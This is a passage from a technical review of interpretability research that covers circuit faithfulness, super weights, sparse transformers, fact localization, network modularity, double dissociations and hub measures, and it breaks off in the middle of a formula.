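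Real circuits behave in the same way. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) measured faithfulness while adding components in order of importance. On two of three tasks, faithfulness tended to be higher when the remaining components were replaced with their average activations than with zeros. Hand-built circuits also outperformed automatically discovered circuits of the same size. A better search may therefore find a smaller circuit, so the size of a discovered circuit is only an upper limit on how many components the behavior needs under that test. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) plots the loss in performance against the number of connections, with a separate curve for each kind of replacement.

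Wang and colleagues (2023) found the best-known circuit in a language model by hand in GPT-2 Small. It completes sentences with the name of the person who receives something, which is the task behind the self-repair results on copying names. They reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. The score was much higher when they neutralized connections instead of whole components, and lower when they neutralized components at every word position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores below zero, and others gave scores above 100 percent, which can happen because some of the neutralized parts normally reduce the model's preference for the right name. Even with the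 original method, the score varied widely from sentence to sentence, so the circuit did not match the model on many sentences despite a good average.

Whether a component belongs to a circuit can depend on the test, even when the program the model runs is fully known. Miller and colleagues found this in a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had produced from a known program. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros destroys information the program needs. So the connection counts as part of the circuit when tested with zeros, but not when tested with an activation from another input. The experimenter has to decide whether working out the positions is part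 of the task.

### Several circuits for one behavior

Even with a fixed method, the search can return different circuits for the same behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC, an algorithm that tests a model's connections and prunes each one if replacing it changes the output by less than a threshold. The task was to copy a target word. Each prompt contained five random words, the target, ten distracting words, and the same five words again, after which the model had to produce the target. The study varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

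Circuits for rare words were larger than circuits for common words and contained different connections. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues concluded that the circuits differed because the circuit-finding algorithm samples from a family of interchangeable circuits, not because the models process rare words separately. This conclusion is credible partly because the same procedure detected a difference in small transformers that they had trained to use two separate mechanisms.

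The size of these circuits also depended on the threshold. Moving it one step up or down made a circuit two to three times larger or smaller, but changed how well circuits transferred between word groups by at most 5.5 percentage points. Proportions and counts can also point in opposite directions. The circuit used to set the threshold had 33 percent of the connections in the smallest model and only 2.6 percent in the largest. In absolute terms, that is about 440 connections against 2,100, so the circuit with the smaller share has nearly five times as many parts. (The two circuits were not equally faithful, so even this comparison is rough.)

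The choice of search method may matter more than any of this. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched for circuits for six tasks in five recent open models, using two methods that estimate the effects of all components at once. Of the components that either method selected for the same task, only 23 percent were selected by both. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56 percent.

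### Single weights that disable a model

The most extreme claims that a few components matter come from removal experiments. In 2023, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* reported that changing one parameter of a 13-billion-parameter model made it lose its competence in language. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, named such parameters "super weights" and gave a method for finding them with a single run of the model. Setting one super weight to zero could raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

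Researchers at Apple list between one and six super weights in each of nine models. All are in the matrices that write the MLP blocks' output into the residual stream, mostly in early layers. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did little harm.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports a replication in which zeroing the listed weights in five models caused all five to collapse. For OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, the researchers zeroed the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix and saw no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because the original method identifies them by spikes in activation, not by the size of the weights.

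Whole neurons can have similar effects. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked neurons by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input, then zeroed them in that order until perplexity on a short text had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 28 neurons in the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek models they tested. They asked one 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after they zeroed the first neuron, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third.

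Qin and colleagues report that a few neurons per hundred million are critical, but that fraction depends on what they count as a neuron. Their figures imply about 125 million neurons in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Li and Subramani count the neurons in MLP blocks in the usual way and find at most about 350,000 in any model they studied, including Llama models of the same size.

We can infer little from these results about how many components an ability uses. According to Apple, a super weight produces one very large activation that persists through the later layers and has the same size and position whatever the prompt. This activation lowers the probability of common words such as "the". The weight seems to work more like a fixed setting that all the later layers rely on than like a store of knowledge. If so, replacing the activation with its average at the same position should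 do far less damage than removing the weight, as it did for the constant neurons in the arithmetic networks of Sager and colleagues.

Some abilities also partly survive the removal of important weights. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, perplexity rose more than four-thousandfold, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73 to 61 percent, still well above the 25 percent or so expected from guessing. The weights a model needs are evidently not always good ones to train to improve it. When the same researchers trained only the largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices of OLMo-1B instead raised accuracy from 61 to 64 percent, although they ran this comparison only once.

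Mixture-of-experts models may be less fragile. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched several of them for super weights. All had suspicious spikes in activation, but zeroing the suspected weights made only one model, Qwen3-MoE, produce gibberish. Its three super weights were in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. Wesel suggests that most of these models were trained to share work evenly among experts, which prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable. The test was small, and nobody has trained matched models to check this explanation. Balancing the work also does not make all experts equally important, since removing one expert near the input of Mixtral is especially harmful.

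### Models trained to be sparse

A very small circuit can be enough for a task in a model trained to have such circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

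The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation on ordinary code. They repeated the search at a range of performance levels, for both the sparse model and an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at every level.

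The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (individual neurons and channels) and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP block detect whether a quotation mark is present and which type it is. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing only the small circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

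Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted, correctly, that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, which is some evidence that those models use a similar method, but not that they use as few components.

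These circuits show that a few components can be enough for simple abilities, but they don't show that ordinary models use so few, because the training procedure forced the computation to be compact. A sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. For harder tasks, the circuits were larger, and some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

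### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

Arithmetic in ordinary language models relies on many more components. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, with numbers up to 1,000. They used activation patching to find a circuit of most of the MLP blocks and a few attention heads, which copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, based on the logit of the right answer on problems the model solved correctly.

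The experimenters then ranked the neurons in the MLP blocks of the second half of the model, where the answer forms. Keeping 200 neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5 percent, was enough for the model to answer correctly. This comes to 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations, not counting the earlier MLP blocks in the circuit, which they kept whole. About 45 percent of the neurons important for one operation were not important for any other.

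Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, the two together would raise 158, 168 and 178 the most, and further rules could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by the kinds of problem that activated them, and classed 91 percent of the 3,200 as following at least one such rule. They call this a "bag of heuristics" because the model adds up many weak, independent hints instead of following a procedure such as borrowing and carrying digits.

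In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic described a related arrangement in its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 using parallel pathways. One estimates the sum, another computes its last digit exactly, and later parts of the model combine the two results to get 95. Anthropic found these pathways by replacing parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues caution that circuits found this way may partly reflect the approximation.

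If a model chooses among many narrow rules, different prompts for the same task should activate different neurons. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the top 10 percent of neurons by estimated effect, then measured what share of these were also in the top 10 percent for at least half of the task's prompts. The median share across models and tasks was only 3.9 percent. When they used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as components instead, it was 88.6 percent. An ability can therefore need far more neurons across all its prompts than for any one prompt, but counting heads and blocks will hardly show this difference.

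### Where is a fact?

A single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, seems more likely than arithmetic to have a definite location. Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for such locations with a method called causal tracing. They first ran the model normally on a prompt about a fact and stored its activations. Next, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activation at one layer and one token, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Among the MLP blocks, restoring those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had the strongest effect. They then made the model give a new answer by changing the weights of an MLP block in this region. This seemed to confirm that they had found where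 the fact was.

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that a successful edit at the suggested location doesn't by itself show that stronger tracing results go with better edits, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other place would work better. They therefore compared tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. The traced location did not predict which layer was best to edit, and edits could work well in layers where tracing had found little.

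This can happen because tracing and editing test different things. Suppose layer 5 adds "Paris" to the residual stream, and later layers carry it to the output. Restoring layer 5 brings the answer back, so tracing identifies layer 5. But new weights in layer 8 could add a strong signal for "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up, which would change the answer without changing layer 5. The edit would work because layer 8 affects the output, whether or not it helped recall the original fact.

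The question "Where is the fact?" can therefore mean at least three things: which activations are enough to restore the answer, which components the model needs to recall the fact, and which weights can be changed to produce a different answer. Causal tracing addresses only the first. The second is especially hard to answer for facts, because later layers can compensate for a removed one (the Hydra effect). The difference between the first and third matters in practice to engineers, because making a model say "Rome" does not establish that the information "Paris" is gone.

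Research on groups of related facts is also evidence against the idea that a model stores an ability in a single location. Liu and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Subramanian and colleagues, found neurons specific to a relation, such as the one between a company and its founder. Many such neurons contributed cumulatively to the model's knowledge of a relation. Some neurons served several relations, and switching off the neurons for one relation could affect the model's answers about others.

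## Do different functions use different components?

An engineer who wants to remove one ability from a network and keep the others needs to know whether the abilities share components, not just how many each one uses. Two abilities might each depend on forty experts and have all forty in common, or none. Structural measures of separation identify groups of neurons with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Functional measures compare what the groups do, or what goes wrong when an experimenter damages them. A network can be highly modular on a structural measure but barely modular on a functional one.

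### Counting connections within and between groups

The usual structural measure is graph modularity, written Q. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. Q is the share of edges that lie inside groups, minus the share expected there if the edges ran at random but every node kept its number of edges:

Q = Σ over groups g of [ e_g/m − (d_g/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, e_g is the number inside group g, and d_g is the number of edge ends at the group's nodes.

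If two triangles are joined by one edge and each triangle is a group, six of the seven edges lie inside a group. Each triangle has 7 of the 14 edge ends, so random wiring would put (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 of the edges inside groups, and Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. If the two nodes at the ends of the joining edge swap groups, only two edges lie inside a group and Q falls to about −0.21. Q therefore describes a particular grouping of the nodes. The maximum Q for g equal groups is 1 − 1/g, so 0.36 is fairly high for two groups (maximum 0.5) but low for ten (maximum 0.9).

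Researchers have to represent a trained network as a graph before they can look for groups in it. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) does this in two ways, both with neurons as the nodes. In the first, the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons, so only neurons in neighboring layers have edges between them. In the second, it is the squared rank correlation between the two neurons' activations over many images, so neurons can have a strong edge without being directly connected. Both versions ignore signs, so they treat a neuron that excites another the same as one that inhibits it.

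They then chose groups by spectral clustering, which looks for a grouping with a low normalized cut. To calculate the cut, divide the total strength of the edges leaving each group by the total strength of all edge ends in the group, add up the results, and halve the sum. For the two triangles this gives ½(1/7 + 1/7) = 1/7. Finding the best grouping exactly is infeasible for a large graph, so the algorithm approximates it:

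1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix W, and each node's total edge strength on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Solve Lu = λDu, where L = D − W, and keep the k solutions u with the smallest λ.
3. Give each neuron k coordinates, namely its entries in those k vectors.
4. Group the neurons whose points lie close together.

If the graph consisted of k pieces with no edges between them, exactly k of the λ would be zero, and neurons in the same piece would have the same coordinates. A few weak edges between the pieces scatter the points only slightly. But the algorithm returns k groups for any graph, even a random one, so finding groups doesn't by itself show that a network has modules.

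### Groups of neurons in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues therefore tested whether the groups did anything distinctive. They reasoned that if a group alone carries out a necessary subtask, removing the group should reduce accuracy, a property they called importance. If the group does only that subtask, its neurons should respond to related features of the input, a property they called coherence. They split each cluster by layer and compared every resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The networks ranged from small ones that recognize digits to large ones that classify photographs.

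In every kind of network where they removed groups of neurons, more groups ranked as unusually important than chance would produce. But the average importance of a group varied between networks. On a scale where 1 means as important as a random group, groups clustered by their weights averaged 1.2 in one large photograph classifier and 0.68 in a medium-sized one. The clustering evidently found some very important groups, along with many that mattered less than neurons chosen at random.

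Removing a group seldom hurt some classes of image much more than others, so the networks did not seem to have one group for dogs and another for trucks. However, images generated to excite all of a group's neurons at once usually produced a stronger response in clustered groups than in random ones. The neurons in a clustered group thus seem to respond to the same visual features, which several classes have in common. In a side experiment, networks had to add two digits shown next to each other and give the last digit of the sum. Almost all the groups in the first layer responded to only one half of the image.

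Duplicate neurons could produce the same results, because their similar weights and activity would put them in one group and they would respond to the same image. Hod and colleagues answer that grouping by activity should put duplicates together more easily than grouping by weights, yet it gave no better results overall. Their answer is reasonable for most of their networks, but not for the medium-sized photograph classifier, where the activity-based groups were much more coherent than the weight-based ones.

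### Selectivity and overlap

Functional measures can start with two tasks and test which components each one uses. Selectivity compares the two tasks for a single component. If the component's average activation is a on one task and b on the other, and neither is negative, a common index is (a − b)/(a + b). A neuron that averages 3 on arithmetic and 1 on poetry scores 0.5. The network might not use that neuron's activity for either task, so a stricter version replaces each activation with how much ablating the neuron reduces performance on that task.

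The simplest index of overlap between two tasks divides the number of components that both tasks use by the number that at least one of them uses. The result means little unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. If each task used a random tenth of the neurons, 1 percent of the neurons would serve both tasks and 19 percent would serve at least one, for an overlap of about 5 percent. With larger components, such as whole layers, each task might use 90 percent of them, and the overlap expected by chance would be 82 percent. The index also does not distinguish functions that share neurons but occupy different directions in the layer's activity.

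Low overlap between circuits can also be misleading. Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common words, but these turned out to be interchangeable parts of one mechanism. Testing whether a circuit found for one task also supports another is therefore more informative than counting the parts that two circuits share.

### Inferring modules from damage

Neuropsychologists can't list the components that a task uses, so they infer separation from patterns of damage. One patient with a selective deficit is weak evidence, because the impaired task may just demand more of a component that both tasks share. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with an injured knee who can walk but not run. Both activities use the same knee, but running demands more of it.

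A second patient with the opposite deficit seems to rule out this explanation. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two patients with reading disorders. One read all the regular and invented words in a test but only 47 percent of the irregular words (an English example is "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint"). The other read 90 percent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers inferred that reading uses one module that looks up known words and another that applies spelling rules.

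Inferring separate components from a double dissociation between two patients requires a model of the mind. According to *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, the inference assumes that the cognitive system consists of discrete components, each with its own function, and that damage can affect one and spare the rest.

It also needs a strong double dissociation, in which each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks. Suppose mild damage leaves one patient with scores of 80 percent on task 1 and 60 percent on task 2, and severe damage leaves another with 20 and 40 percent. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outperforms the second on both. A single resource can produce this pattern if performance on task 1 starts higher but falls faster as the resource shrinks, so Bullinaria distinguishes it from a strong double dissociation.

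### Plaut's network

The best-known counterexample to the inference is *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995). It reproduced opposite deficits in reading abstract and concrete words by damaging a network that pronounces words by way of their meanings and has no separate parts for the two kinds of word. At least in the patients it was meant to explain, the deficits meet the stricter condition. One patient read 55 percent of abstract words but only 36 percent of concrete ones, and another read 67 percent of concrete words but only 13 percent of abstract ones.

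In this network, letter units feed a small hidden layer, which activates units for features of meaning. A set of clean-up units exchanges activity with the meaning units and pulls a roughly correct pattern toward the nearest meaning the network has learned. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefit more from the clean-up. Removing connections from the letter units mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words.

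A strong double dissociation can arise even when abstract and concrete words both use the same two pathways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that abstract words get 80 percent of their support from pathway 1 and 20 percent from pathway 2, while concrete words get 40 percent from pathway 1 and 60 percent from pathway 2. Destroying pathway 1 leaves abstract words with 20 percent of their support and concrete words with 60 percent. Destroying pathway 2 leaves abstract words with 80 percent and concrete words with 40 percent.

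Bullinaria replies that the two damaged places contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so we should expect opposite deficits, and that the only dispute is over whether to call the places modules. I think this is right about damage to different pathways. The deficits reveal some separation, in that different functions rely on different components to different degrees. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has one part for abstract words and another for concrete words.

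This reply does not cover another of Plaut's results. Malharin and colleagues point out that random damage to either pathway sometimes produced one deficit and sometimes the opposite. They looked for the same effect in a simpler network that connects letters to meanings with no hidden layer. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had more trouble with concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units disproportionately affected only concrete words, so even this simple network had developed some division of labor.

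However, the evidence that damage to a single pathway can produce opposite deficits is weaker than it looks. Malharin and colleagues counted any copy that did worse on one kind of word than the other, and with a hundred copies scattered around an average, a few will show the less common deficit by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) explain the apparent double dissociations in their own single-mechanism network the same way, as the tails of a bell curve. Evidence from patients calls for similar caution, because neuropsychologists are most likely to write about the most extreme cases.

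### Do larger networks still show the effect?

Such luck should matter less in a larger network, where each connection contributes less to the output. Bullinaria and Chater found in 1995 that the double dissociations they saw in small networks turned into single dissociations as the networks became more distributed. Regular items survived damage better than irregular ones, whichever units or connections the experimenters removed. This happens because regular items require similar weight changes, which reinforce one another during training, so the network learns these items sooner and it takes more damage to cause errors on them.

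Bullinaria tests whether a network is large enough by comparing each unit's contribution to an output with the total input to that output. With 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total because others canceled them, so losing one unit could change the output greatly. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were larger than the total. He concludes that a simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for the task. Plaut's network had only 10 units in its hidden layer and 10 clean-up units for meaning, so chance effects of individual units could well explain some of the opposite deficits within one pathway.

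Size does not make the inference fully reliable, though. Bullinaria also obtained a strong double dissociation in a fully distributed network when the irregular items were common and the regular ones rare. Frequency and regularity both protect an item from damage, but to different degrees as damage increases. Real languages have this combination, since their irregular words tend to be common.

Opposite deficits can also come from disturbances during learning. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to form English past tenses. When they removed 80 percent of the connections before training, it got 75 percent of regular verbs and 22 percent of exceptions right. When they instead hid the regular ending from the network 60 percent of the time, as if a child couldn't hear it, it got 38 percent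 of regular verbs and 97 percent of exceptions right. Without either disturbance, it got all the verbs right. This is a clear counterexample to inferring separate components from opposite deficits in developmental disorders. It bears less directly on what lesions to a trained network can show, because only one of the two disturbances damaged the network itself.

Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle, so each inference from a deficit to the architecture of the mind has to be judged individually, alongside other evidence. Inferences from deficits are easier to check in artificial networks, because researchers can repeat a lesion on many random sets of connections to see whether a selective deficit is typical or due to chance.

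### Does a modular structure guarantee separate functions?

Researchers can also build modules into an artificial network and test whether they specialize in different functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two groups of 100 neurons, each densely connected internally. Each group received its own handwritten digit as input. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and one was even. The groups therefore had to exchange only one bit of information, whether a digit was odd.

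The experimenters varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that existed. The share of all connections that are inside a group is 1/(1 + p). Random wiring would give 1/2, so Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2. Q falls from almost 0.5 with a single connection in each direction to 0 when every neuron connects to every other.

They measured specialization with the same kind of index as selectivity, (a − b)/(a + b), where a is a group's score on its own digit and b is its score on the other group's digit. They obtained the scores in three ways. First, they retrained a small readout and tested how well it recovered each digit from the group. Second, they searched for the 5 percent of the network's weights that best recognized each digit and counted how many were in each group. Third, they measured how similar a group's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

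On the readout and activity measures, specialization began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 1 percent of the possible connections between the groups existed. On the weight measure, it did not increase substantially until Q reached about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which a network scientist would call strongly modular for two groups, the groups could have little or no specialization. One percent of the possible connections is still 100 in each direction, far more than are needed to send one bit. Training also gave no reward for keeping the rest of each group's information out of the other group.

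In a later study with smaller modules, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization even above Q = 0.4 and tested what else affects it. The modules specialized only when the two digits varied independently, so that one was not a good guide to the other. They specialized more when neurons or connections were scarce. The number of connections between the modules mattered most when each module received only its own digit. If both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, because the modules specialized once a single one was too small to recognize both. Specialization also changed as the network processed its input, so one measurement at the end can miss part of it.

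These results are a reason for caution about claims based on Q alone. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) trained networks under constraints derived from recordings of a mouse's visual cortex. Some versions reached a Q of 0.4 to 0.5, which they interpret as the emergence of distinct functional subnetworks, but Béna and Goodman's networks show that such values don't establish distinct functions. Good performance didn't require a high Q either. One of the two best versions was strongly modular and had accuracies of 92, 87 and 95 percent on three tasks, while the other was less strongly modular and scored 99, 88 and 95 percent.

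### Training that produces modules

Ordinary training often mixes functions even when a task has cleanly separable parts. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025), networks trained to remember two independent streams of input developed neurons that responded to combinations of both, unless training also penalized the information that two groups of neurons shared. With the penalty, the groups specialized in function before their connections separated.

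Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, obtained modules without grouping the neurons in advance. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a curved function of only one input. A modular solution would use four separate channels, but far more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later, and ordinary training found one of those.

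The experimenters then added random noise to the neurons during training. When the noise had the same strength everywhere, the network stayed mixed. When more active neurons received more noise, as in the brain, four channels appeared. The difference follows from the extra error that noise causes in the next layer. If a neuron has activation h and the variance of its noise is proportional to |h|^α, the expected extra squared error is proportional to

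Σ w² · |h|^α

where the sum runs over all the neurons' outgoing weights w. With α = 0 this is the sum of the squared weights, which doesn't change when the network rotates a layer's activity into a mixture and rotates it back. Mixing is then free. With α = 1 or 2, activity that passes through a heavily used neuron has a cost, and a neuron that responds to irrelevant inputs adds to the error without helping the output. Qian and colleagues could drop the noise and add this sum to the training objective as a penalty, and the network still became modular. The form of the neurons mattered too. The effect was weaker with neurons whose output levels off at high input, and absent in a purely linear network trained with noise on ordinary inputs.

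They found the number of modules as spectral clustering does, by counting the eigenvalues λ close to zero. When a task involved mixing two of the inputs before applying the four functions, the network had three modules in its first layer and four in the later ones, so it mixed inputs only where the task required it.

This method needs a lot of data because the network has to learn that an output does not depend on the other inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of training examples grows roughly as D · m^D, where D is the number of separate inputs and m is the number of examples needed for one. With m = 5, that is 50 examples for two inputs and 2,500 for four. Given enough data, the modular networks coped better with noise after training. The claim about generalization concerns networks that were modular from the start, which learned how the parts of a task combine and performed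 well on inputs far outside their training data.

### Language and reasoning in language models

An ordinary language model does not receive separate inputs for grammar and logic, so the digit experiments suggest that its functions will overlap unless something in training keeps them apart. Arithmetic fits this expectation. Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and found that more than half of the neurons important for one were also important for at least one other, compared with about 4 percent for random sets of the same size. Each operation also had many neurons of its own.

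For more varied tasks, circuits are harder to compare because they also depend on the search method. In Li and Subramani's comparison, changing the search method could alter a circuit more than changing the task. A difference between a linguistic circuit and a reasoning circuit is therefore weak evidence that the two functions use different components, unless it is larger than the difference between repeated searches for the same circuit.

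Two tasks may share some components only because every task needs them. For example, the single expert near Mixtral's input mattered for every task that Dixit and colleagues tested. Tasks that share such a component can still be handled by otherwise separate systems. To test whether two abilities share anything more specific, an experimenter has to exclude the components that every task needs.

In the super-weight experiments, removing two super weights from OLMo-7B made its ability to predict text collapse, but the model kept three-quarters of its advantage over guessing on science questions. This difference may arise because the science questions are an easier task, rather than because knowledge and reasoning use different components from fluent language. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to rank a few options correctly, whereas predicting text well requires sensible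 probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens. Damage to components that both tasks share could therefore leave the model able to answer questions but unable to predict text well.

The case for separate components would be stronger if another lesion did the reverse, leaving text prediction almost intact while reducing the answers to guesses. One could test this by removing the 40 experts that Mixtral needs for school math problems. If this hardly changed the model's predictions of ordinary text, those experts would be good candidates for components needed for reasoning but not for fluent language.

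## Does information converge on a central set of components?

Two functions that rely on different components can still exchange information through a shared hub, so evidence that a network's functions are separate does not show whether the network has a center. A hub must receive information from many sources and send it to many later components. Researchers look for hubs in a network's connections or in the statistics of its activity.

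### Stars, rings and rows

The standard index of centralization comes from research on human groups. Experiments at MIT in the late 1940s had linked people's positions in a communication network to how efficiently the group solved problems and whom its members saw as their leader. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, reviewed the many measures that followed and proposed a general form for them. A network is centralized to the extent that its most central node exceeds all the others:

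C = Σ [c(p*) − c(pᵢ)] / (the largest value this sum can have with the same number of nodes)

Here c(pᵢ) is the centrality of node i and p* is the most central node. The simplest measure of centrality is a node's degree, its number of edges. In a star of five nodes, the center has four edges and each outer node has one, so the differences add up to 4 × 3 = 12. No graph of five nodes has a larger sum, so the star scores 12/12 = 1. In a ring, every node has two edges, so all the differences are zero and the ring scores 0.

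Freeman also considered betweenness, which counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a node, and closeness, which is higher when a node's paths to all the others are short. Both also give 1 for the star and 0 for the ring, but the three kinds of centrality give different values for graphs between these extremes. Five nodes in a row score 0.17 by degree and 0.42 by betweenness, because the middle node has no more edges than its neighbors but lies on more of the shortest paths. A star whose four outer nodes are also linked in a row scores 0.50 by degree and only 0.29 by betweenness, because the center is still linked to every other node but some of the shortest paths between outer nodes now bypass it.

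Centralization measures how much a single node dominates, so it is a poor test for a hub made of several nodes. The network from the first section that averages 1,000 temperature readings through ten middle neurons has a degree centralization of only 0.54. Freeman's graphs are also undirected, so they don't distinguish gathering information from sending it out.

### The waist of an hourglass

Measures based on paths from inputs to outputs deal with both problems. Sabrin and Dovrolis (2016), in *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks*, score each node by multiplying the number of paths that reach it from the inputs by the number that lead from it to the outputs. The core is the smallest set of nodes that together lie on at least a chosen share of all input-output paths, such as 90 percent. Finding the smallest set is infeasible in a large network, so their algorithm adds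 one node at a time. It takes the node with the most paths, removes it, recounts the paths and repeats.

To judge whether a core is small, they compare it with the core of a flattened network in which every input-output path becomes a direct edge:

H = 1 − (size of the core) / (size of the flattened network's core)

In the averaging network, 100 paths lead into each middle neuron and 1,000 lead out, so each neuron lies on 100,000 of the million paths, and nine of them cover 90 percent of the paths. Without the middle neurons, covering 90 percent takes 900 inputs, so H = 1 − 9/900 = 0.99. In the network of a hundred separate channels, the core has 90 nodes with or without the middle neurons, so H = 0.

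Sabrin and Dovrolis applied the measure to software, metabolism and court citations. In the program OpenSSH, three of about 1,300 functions covered 80 percent of the paths. These functions send packets, receive packets and run commands. Before counting, they removed the functions that handle logging and errors, which many other functions call but which reveal little about the program's design. An analyst looking for hubs in a language model similarly has to decide whether to exclude components that every task needs, such as the expert near Mixtral's input.

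The result also depends on which paths are counted. *The hourglass organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* compares eleven rules for choosing paths from sensory to motor neurons in *C. elegans*, a roundworm whose neural connections biologists have mapped. Allowing paths one step longer than the shortest increased the number of paths about tenfold. In *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect*, a core of eight neurons covered 90 percent of the paths in the hermaphrodite worm, and a core of nine did so in the male. Only four neurons belonged to both cores.

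Path counts are less useful for most artificial networks. If every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, all the neurons in a layer lie on the same number of paths, and training doesn't change that number. The core then consists of most of the neurons in the narrowest layer. Any hub that forms during training must therefore be identified from the weights.

### Adding up weighted routes

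Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, account for the weights by multiplying them along each route and adding the products. Suppose an input reaches an output through two hidden neurons. The weights are 0.5 and 2 on the first route, which multiply to 1, and 1 and −1 on the second, which multiply to −1. Counting paths gives two routes, but adding the products gives zero.

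If a matrix W holds all the weights, its kth power Wᵏ contains these sums for all routes of k steps. Sharma and colleagues combine the different lengths in a measure called the resolvent:

R = Σ (αW/λ)ᵏ

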